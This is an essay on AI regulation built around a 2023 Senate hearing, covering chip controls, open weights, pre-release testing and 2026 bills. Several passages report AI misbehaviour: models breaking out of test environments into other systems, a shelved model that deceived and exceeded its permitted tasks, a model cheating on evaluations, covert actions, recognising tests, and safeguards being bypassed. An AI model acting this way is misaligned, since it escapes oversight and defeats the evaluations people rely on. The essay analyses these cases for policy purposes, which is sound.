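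Russell proposed a much more ambitious use of hardware, aimed at people who would ignore any register. Ordinary computers run any program unless security software identifies it as malicious. Russell wanted computers that run a program only after confirming that it is safe. Anyone who wanted to run forbidden software would then have to make their own chips, which he told the senators would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

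In the simple version, the computer checks for a digital signature from an approved software producer. Phones and games consoles already work in much this way. A signature proves who made a program but not that it is safe, and someone has to decide which producers to approve. Russell preferred a version that did without what he called "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities", in which each program comes with its own proof of safety. The computer scientist George Necula described this technique, proof-carrying code, in 1997. It works as follows:

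1. The machine's owner sets an exact rule, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it.
2. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the rule and attaches the proof.
3. The machine goes through the program's instructions and works out what would have to be true for the program to obey the rule.
4. The machine checks that the attached proof establishes exactly that, and runs the program only if every step is valid.

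Suppose a program adds up a list of 100 numbers. The machine determines that the program is safe if it never reads past item 100. The proof shows that the program's counter starts at 1, goes up by 1 each time and stops at 100. If a hacker changes the 100 to 200, the old proof is no longer valid and the machine won't run the program. Because the machine checks the proof itself, it doesn't have to trust the program's producer. Checking a proof is quick, although finding one can be hard, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

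This works for memory because "reads only its own memory" has an exact meaning. Russell acknowledged that nobody has an equally exact definition of safe AI. Whether an answer about viruses is dangerous depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next, none of which is in the program. Since 2023, AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so producing the proof is less of an obstacle, but there is still no suitable statement to prove.

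Neural networks are also difficult to prove safe. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies numbers. Whether the model is dangerous depends on its weights, which the program treats as data. A proof that the program handles memory correctly would be equally valid for a harmless model and a dangerous one. A useful proof would have to cover the behaviour of billions of weights, and nobody understands how they work well enough to write one.

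Some narrower rules are exact enough to be useful. A machine could be built to run only programs proven to contact no addresses outside a list. This might have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face's systems, provided they had no route through an address on the list. Ordinary network controls can enforce a similar rule without proof if the operator sets them up properly, but Russell's version would also bind operators who don't want to restrict their programs.

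Russell called the switch "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users. Chips already in use would not have the new check, but if the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, today's chips will make up less than 3% of the total in three years. They would still pose some risk, because better algorithms would let people do more with them, but most of the world's capacity could change over quickly if the few large chipmakers cooperated.

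### Checking where a chip is

Governments have shown more interest in a simpler hardware check of a chip's location. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for export-controlled chips. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it, and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested.

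In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected strongly to going further. He wrote that Nvidia's chips should not have kill switches or back doors, because hackers could use them too. This is a serious objection to any remote control over chips, but it is weaker against Russell's proposal, in which the chip checks programs by itself and nobody outside can switch the chip off.

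By late 2026 Nvidia had accepted some checks on who uses its chips. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, reports that Nvidia will require neo-clouds, companies that rent out computing power, to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their users. Three days after the announcement, senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chip smuggling. Checking users is a better response to rental than checking chips, because a customer in China can train a model on a chip that never leaves its licensed location. But the tool covers only companies that deal openly with Nvidia, and a smuggler with chips in China has no reason to install it.

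## Theft and open release of trained models

A trained model is a file, so unlike a chip, it can cross a border without being physically carried. The 175 billion weights in Russell's example take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit on a portable drive and take about 47 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Amodei included trained models in the AI supply chain and wrote that they were vulnerable to "export" through cybertheft or uncontrolled release. Either way, people who could not have afforded to train the model get the finished version, and nobody can retrieve every copy.

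### Protecting weights from thieves

Amodei wanted the law to require developers to store frontier models under "stringent cybersecurity standards". Anthropic published its own security recommendations on the day of the hearing. The main one was two-party control, under which no employee can access a model's weights without a colleague's approval. This protects against a dishonest employee or a hacker who has stolen one employee's password. Amodei wrote that Anthropic itself was still "moving to implement" the recommendations.

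By 2025 the leading companies had security rules that became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 4 included two-party control and a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Models are so large that this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits a second, a 3-terabyte model would take about four weeks to copy. Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most capable governments. RAND concluded in 2024 that companies would need help from national security agencies to stop those governments.

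US law requires much less than Amodei proposed. Congress has set no security standard for model weights. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights, but the developers decide what the plan contains. They have to report a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, which is too late for the report to help prevent that harm.

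Secure storage also does not prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused five Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of illicit distillation. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic estimated that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. Amodei did not mention distillation at the hearing. It is harder to prevent than theft because it requires only the access that any customer has.

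### LLaMA and the senators' letter

Blumenthal brought up open release near the end of the hearing, with Meta's LLaMA as his main example. In February 2023 Meta had offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. On 6 June Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complaining that Meta had released the model with too little thought about misuse. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a message pretending to be from someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it.

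Meta released Llama 2 a week before the hearing, this time letting almost anyone download it. SemiAnalysis describes it as the first open model to approach the frontier. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal acknowledged that Llama 2 came with more documentation of safety work but suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's agenda. He also mentioned people who had adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights, to make sexual images of people without their consent.

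Everyone at the hearing called the open release of trained models "open source", a term that Amodei thought "a little bit of a misnomer". He said it made people think of small developers, when these models came from large companies that had spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The term is also technically wrong for most of these models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases reviewed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

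### What the witnesses proposed

While discussing elections, Bengio said governments could stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, because he worried that people would adapt them to behave like internet trolls. Later he made a milder proposal, that government define what makes a model dangerous, keep the definition up to date, and make sure developers carefully evaluate new models before releasing them. The milder proposal fits better with his record, since he had advocated open source for his whole career and thought that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous.

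He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI like the ones they have for biology and medicine. Universities usually can't afford to train large models, but he worried that a rich bad actor might use their code. Such boards would be a fairly weak safeguard, because someone who can pay to train a frontier model can also pay programmers to write the code, and a board would have to judge how dangerous a method was before anyone had used it on a large scale.

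Amodei was less worried than Bengio about the open models of the time. He considered their risks "relatively limited" and thought the benefits of small and medium-sized ones might outweigh the harms. He objected to the trend towards larger ones, which he called "a very dangerous path". A company that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, revoke a user's access and alter the model if something goes wrong, but it loses these abilities once it publishes the weights. People who have the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests, so Amodei challenged advocates of open release to find safeguards that are harder to remove.

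Safeguards on a hosted model can fail, but access to the model can then be restricted. Fortune reports that Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and exposed the underlying hacking abilities of Mythos, another of the company's models. The US government then temporarily placed export controls on both. It could not have restricted access this way if the weights had already been on thousands of computers around the world.

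### Bombs and uranium

Bengio quoted Hinton's question of whether people would allow open source for nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Hardly anyone would say yes, so openness must have some limit. But the comparison doesn't establish that language models are beyond that limit, because a bomb has only one use, while a model that can help with an attack can also write software and explain chemistry homework.

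Russell's comparison is better because uranium also has peaceful uses. He imagined a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer who buys several pounds and makes a bomb. The company could print a warning on the packet not to keep more than three ounces in one place, but nobody would think this freed it from liability. Russell concluded that the open source community should start thinking about whether it ought to be liable for releasing things that are "ripe for misuse".

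The danger of uranium depends largely on how enriched it is. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it much further, usually to about 90%. This supports Amodei's view that later open models need different treatment from those of 2023. But enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant, whereas removing a model's refusals costs little. A model file can also be copied indefinitely, unlike a supermarket's stock of uranium.

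The comparison is weaker on causation, because the bomb maker needed uranium, while someone who misuses an open model might have done just as well with another model or a search engine. A court would have to decide how much difference the release made.

Licensing of sellers, rather than liability, keeps uranium out of supermarkets. The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law, caps what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident, because the damage could exceed any company's means. A pandemic would raise the same problem. Liability would probably work better for fraud or sexual images, where the harm is common enough for courts to assess and small enough for a company to pay for.

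Russell also wanted a way to trace harmful output back to the model that produced it, and then to that model's source. Earlier in the hearing he had described an encrypted store of everything a model produces, which a social media platform could check before accepting text. This could work for a hosted model. But someone running a downloaded model, the kind Russell was discussing here, has no reason to deposit its output, which makes that output the hardest to trace.

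### The case for publishing weights

None of the witnesses argued for open release, but Hawley stated one of the main premises of the argument for it. He said that the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI. Publishing weights is one of the few measures that directly weakens that control, and Hawley had just co-signed a letter criticising the company that had done the most to publish them.

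LeCun argued for openness before another Senate committee that September. In October he and many others signed a statement organised by Mozilla. They accepted that people could misuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that tight corporate control is not the only way to protect society.

Scrutiny matters most in research. Outsiders who have a model's weights can examine the calculations inside it, test what retraining does to it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. Those who can only send questions to a hosted model see only its answers, and the company can change the model in the middle of a study, withdraw it, or close a critic's account.

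Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by well over a hundred organisations, makes the current version of the argument:

- Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without paying to train one.
- Competition lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI more widely.
- Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier.
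- Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and outsiders may not be able to tell when those models go wrong.
- Defenders against cyberattacks need models about as capable as the attackers' own.

Mozilla gives examples of work that would be hard to do without openly released models. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease offline. The phone model, at least, is small, and Amodei did not want to restrict small models.

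Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, although they offer mostly closed models. It also reports that Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also rely heavily on the success of open-source software, which is an imperfect comparison. Programmers can read source code, find a flaw and send everyone a fix, but they can't read weights that way, and anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old copy.

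Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. Defenders need time in software too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws first, so which side gains more depends partly on how quickly defenders can distribute fixes.

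The argument about concentrated power is the hardest to answer. Safety tests do not reduce that concentration, and they may increase it if only large companies can afford them.

### How far behind open models are

Safeguards on hosted models provide more time the longer open models take to catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a broad index of tests. By this measure the best open model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

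Epoch AI uses a different index and averages the gap since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Comparison | How far open models lag |
|---|---|
| Best open model on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, on the same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
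| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, so 93 days probably underestimates the gap on real work. These comparisons also leave out closed models that companies have not released.

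Even if open models trail hosted ones by ten months, safeguards on a hosted model can keep a dangerous ability from the public for less than a year unless open developers hold it back too. On general tests, the best open models now score well above Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought needed stricter biological safeguards. They may still be less helpful than Opus 4 in biology, because general scores don't establish how helpful a model is in that field.

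### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the text and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. This partly answers the challenge Amodei set in 2023, because users can easily retrain a model to stop refusing but have to teach it any skill it never learned.

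*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's results on a test in which models exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so the published version is still far better at hacking.

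The likely reason is that finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Filtering may work better in biology, because a model can know little virology and still be a good programmer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that small models trained without text on biological threats resisted long attempts to retrain them on it, but could still use such information when the prompt contained it.

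Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Since closed models are still ahead, this standard allows an open model to reach any level that a closed one reached some months earlier. It affects how soon dangerous abilities become public, but sets no permanent limit on what open models should be able to do.

### American policy on open weights

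The Biden administration recommended in 2024 that the government monitor open models without restricting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". American companies still publish weights, as Amazon did with Ergo on 1 December.

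Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The same test would be harder for an open model to pass, because a downloaded model lacks the filters and monitoring that a hosted model can rely on.

When Bengio proposed in 2023 that governments stop the release of large models, the seven companies he mentioned were all American. Today the best open models are Chinese, and an American law can't stop Moonshot from publishing one. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI. China also seems to share some concern about hacking, since in October it proposed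 a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

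## Testing and auditing before release

Amodei's second recommendation to the senators in 2023 was mandatory safety testing, which he still wanted in 2026. He also chose it when Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. He valued chip controls partly because a lead over China would give the United States time for what he called a "testing and auditing regime".

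### What Amodei proposed

Amodei wrote that lawmakers should think of the AI models of the near future as powerful machines, like cars or aeroplanes, that are very useful but can kill people if someone designs them badly or misuses them. Together, his written testimony and his opening statement describe a regime with five parts:

- Developers test new models at regular checkpoints during training, and again before release.
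- National security comes first, including help with biological, cyber or radiological attacks.
- Further tests can cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety, copyright and a system's ability to escape control.
- Outside organisations and the government's own security experts run some of the tests.
- A model that does not meet the standard stays off the market.

The July 2023 commitments had no such bar on release. Amodei told the senators that the aim was "prior restraint", to prevent the harm from ever happening. He also called the tests a "scaffolding", because an organisation that can test for one danger can later add tests for others.

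He was vague about which models should be tested. He recommended the regime for "new and more powerful models", but later on the same page he suggested a law "mandating these tests for all models", which would include a student's class project. His 2026 phrase, "sufficiently capable", is more sensible but circular, because finding out how capable a model is requires testing it. A regulator would probably start with a compute threshold, despite its faults, and use quick screening tests to catch models the threshold misses.

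### Tests during training and models that stay in-house

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Amodei told the senators that models should pass tests "before they can be released to the public at all". His written testimony, unlike his speech, also called for tests during development.

Testing a model during training is technically easy to arrange, because developers regularly save copies of its weights and testers can run one of these. If the copy shows a dangerous ability, the developer can add safeguards or stop training before the ability grows. The interval between tests matters a good deal. If a rule required a test each time total compute quadrupled, a 90-day run at constant speed would be tested on day 22 or 23 and not again until day 90, with three quarters of the training happening between the two tests.

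The difference between the two versions seemed minor in 2023, when companies released most of their best models fairly soon. It matters much more now that they use unreleased models for their own research. Under the spoken version, a company could still use a model that had failed every test to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, as long as it didn't release the model. That version would not have applied to the unreleased model that helped break into Hugging Face.

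The written version would probably have caught some dangers earlier, but it also has a gap. Amodei wanted models to meet set standards "before deployment" but did not specify whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for examinations before both internal and external deployment.

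Testing an unfinished model is itself risky because testers have to run it. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A law that requires more testing therefore also needs rules for containing models during tests.

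### Who has to prove what

Russell placed the burden of proof on the maker. He wrote that providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches must all show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

Amodei's regime sounds similar but requires less. A model can pass tests because it is safe or because the testers missed something, and rare failures are easy to miss. If testers try a model *n* times and it never fails, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, three thousand trials without a failure rule out a rate above one in a thousand. Ruling out a rate above one in ten million takes 30 million such trials, and a popular chatbot can have ten million conversations in a day. The formula holds only if the trials resemble real use, and attackers look for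 requests that nobody tested.

Russell told the senators that the safety standard for nuclear reactors had risen from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million. Nobody can run a reactor long enough to check this, so engineers calculate the risk from the parts. If three independent safety systems each fail once in every thousand times they are needed, all three will fail together once in a billion times. This calculation requires knowing what the parts do and how one failure affects another, and nobody knows that about a neural network. Russell had this kind of knowledge in mind when he said that "analytic predictability" is as essential for safe AI as for an aeroplane's autopilot.

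Russell's principle, strictly applied, would keep every current chatbot off the market, since no company can prove that its model is safe. He instead wanted a set of basic requirements to apply until someone can write a full safety criterion, and he described these requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Amodei compared AI to aviation a few years after the first flights, when people knew very little about what made a plane crash. He wanted rules that would incorporate new knowledge as it arrived. The comparison fairly describes the state of the science, but engineers learned much of what they know about air safety from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Regulators can't plan to learn about engineered pandemics that way. An aeroplane also has one purpose and known limits of speed and height, while users ask a chatbot for almost anything.

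Unlike aeroplanes, AI models can sometimes detect when they are being inspected. The closest parallel is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to.

Even mature tests can fail if the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two crashes later killed 346 people.

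### "In its infancy"

Amodei admitted that the regime he proposed relied on a science that was "in its infancy". He said companies could not easily find everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely, "which is what creates the risk". If nobody could measure the dangers, he said, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He also expected some models to pass the tests and later turn out to be unsafe, so he wanted a way to recall them.

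As a remedy, he proposed public funding for measurement and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the tests. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops standards and measurement methods, and has long tested face recognition software. He also supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed research cloud that would give academics computing power, partly so that work on testing would not depend on companies.

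In 2023 Anthropic proposed giving NIST an extra $15 million and 22 more positions, which would have doubled its AI staff. The sum was small compared with private investment. Russell told the senators that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build AGI, or $15 million every 65 minutes. NIST also has no tradition of policing companies, so it could design tests more easily than it could block sales.

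Recruiting is another difficulty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that government needs people who have worked on frontier-scale models, but almost all of them work outside it, and many are in their 20s. IFP thinks NIST could employ them because the agency can hire flexibly and pay relatively well.

Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. He contrasted Anthropic's biosecurity specialists with the graduate students he thought another company had used for the same task. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he thought fixed requirements mattered less than being able to change the process. He said a test can seem reliable and turn out not to be, "even if you had all the good intent in the world". Amodei was right that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But Blumenthal worried about companies cutting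 corners under commercial pressure, and a flexible process makes that easier unless someone outside the company decides what changes.

### The admission about speed

Only in his written testimony, Amodei conceded "a real possibility" that rigorous standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", because AI systems were hard to control even when developers put safety first. He wrote that this slowdown might be necessary, but he hoped that companies would instead race to be the first to make a system safe enough to pass.

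Russell told the senators that there was "no real tradeoff" between safety and innovation, since an AI system that harms people is not good AI. That is true of the finished product, but making a system safe may take longer than making one that works. Amodei was more candid in conceding this. Whether a required test causes delays is also a rough check on any testing law. If the test never delays a model, either it is very easy or it has already led developers to fix problems beforehand. The second would be a success, but outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

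### From Biden's order to voluntary review

The federal government acted first on the measurement half of Amodei's proposal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but did not require them to meet any particular standard. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

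NIST gained an AI Safety Institute soon after the order. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee that the company had signed a voluntary agreement with NIST in August 2024 to share information and research. The agreement let the government see new models early and gave Anthropic expert help in assessing threats. Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" a system, so under the agreement the government could test a model but not block its release.

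The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) asked for a law to make CAISI permanent.

According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026, 17 months after revoking Biden's, that set up a voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" before release. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before they release it (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Thirty days is long enough for experts to question a model and run written tests, but not for a trial like the one with novices in a biology laboratory, which ran for about eight weeks.

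In a public dispute that June, the government objected to one of Anthropic's products on national security grounds. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that Anthropic denied the flagged technique was dangerous, pointed out that rival models could do the same, and complained that the government had shown it almost no evidence. The article concludes that there was "no neutral way to settle it". An accepted test with a published standard would have given both sides a common basis for their arguments.

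### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino describes four layers of checks, each of which oversees the ones before it:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and guard against hacking by the model.
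2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord covers training, as did Amodei's written proposal but not his speech. But the outside auditor assesses the company's controls rather than testing the model. A company could use excellent procedures to find a danger and still release the model, because none of the four layers forbids it. The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

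*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported that the companies must also set up internal safety teams by then, and that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there is a common standard to audit against.

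### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have given outsiders much closer access than the Accord requires. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Amodei had named in 2023 as a developer of tests for whether AI could escape human control. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

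Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits in terms of access, since people who see a model every day can notice what a short visit would miss. But bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can only publish a warning, and Anthropic can redact part of it and carry on. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment, for example.

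The best example so far of a test stopping a release came from a company acting on its own. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

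This is roughly what Amodei had wanted from a testing regime, and it shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public did not wait long for a new model. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have decided differently without breaking any law. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally.

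### How far the tests can be trusted

Tests now catch more than they did in 2023, as OpenAI's decision suggests, but a good result is still hard to interpret. A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. Better instructions or tools can get more out of the same weights, so a low score shows only the least the model can do. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

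Tests of safeguards can also miss faults. Anthropic tested Fable before release, but researchers at Amazon still found a way around its protections. Amodei had warned in 2023 that some faults would appear only after a model was in use.

Another problem with behavioural tests is that models may recognise them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also noted more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the researchers could not tell how much.

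They could at least see this problem because the model wrote out its reasoning. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it and can better control what it shows. The institute thinks no other method can fully replace it yet.

Test results give stronger grounds for delaying a release than for going ahead with it. A developer has good reason to stop if a model helps with a weapon or deceives its testers. But not finding such behavior is reassuring only to the extent that the testers looked hard and the model behaved as it would outside the test. This supports Amodei's view that research on measurement is as necessary as the tests themselves.

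### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues, who write for the newsletter *Transformer* and favour strong rules, compare them.

| Proposal | Who tests | What a model needs before release |
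|---|---|---|
| Amodei's regime, 2023 | Developers, outside organisations and government experts | A pass under set standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | To meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, though the government can block it |

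The SAFE AI Act is closest to what Amodei wrote in 2023, and in several ways it goes further. Evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, a point his text left ambiguous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act keeps the bar on release but leaves the testing to outside organisations. The FRONTIER Act is weaker than Amodei's proposal on the point he stressed most, because it sets no standard that every model must pass.

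The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be 32 times as long by then. Evaluators need time to recruit staff and write standards, but those standards would have to cover models very different from today's.

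None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

### How Amodei's position changed

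In June 2025 Amodei asked for less than he had in 2023. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted a federal rule requiring leading developers to publish their testing methods, their steps to reduce risk and their criteria for releasing a model. Each company would set its own standards. He made the proposal while opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, so he may have asked for what he thought he could get.

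Anthropic's draft federal bill, which *Politico* published in October 2026, moved further from the 2023 regime. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would assess models for catastrophic risk, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. A lawyer Hashim quotes expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Amodei had endorsed the opposite, a high level of expertise, when Blumenthal asked him about testers.

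The draft also reversed the burden of proof. Under the 2023 proposals, a company would have had to pass before releasing a model. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous, and the court would not have to give any weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of releasing it. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI.

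There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because officials could block models from companies they dislike, and Anthropic had just been through a dispute in which, by its account, the government showed almost no evidence. A court could review the decision soon after the government blocked a model, which would protect companies without leaving the public exposed in the meantime. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

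A month later, in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed much stricter measures: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals restore the compulsory checks of 2023 and extend them to companies' internal use of models, which his opening statement had left out.

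The waiting period would also act on Amodei's earlier admission about speed. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would take eight or nine months, and progress would be a quarter to a third slower. The actual effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models. He still opposes a general pause.

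David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. The charge has some force against compulsory assessments and outside testing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing against the waiting period, which would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

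## Recall, shutdown and incident reporting

Because even good tests miss some dangers, the hearing also covered what to do about a model that is already in use. Russell had the most detailed proposal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he offered four rules as ways to "move fast and fix things", a play on Facebook's old motto about breaking them:

1. People have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
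2. No algorithm may decide to kill a human being.
3. AI systems must have a kill switch, which someone must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
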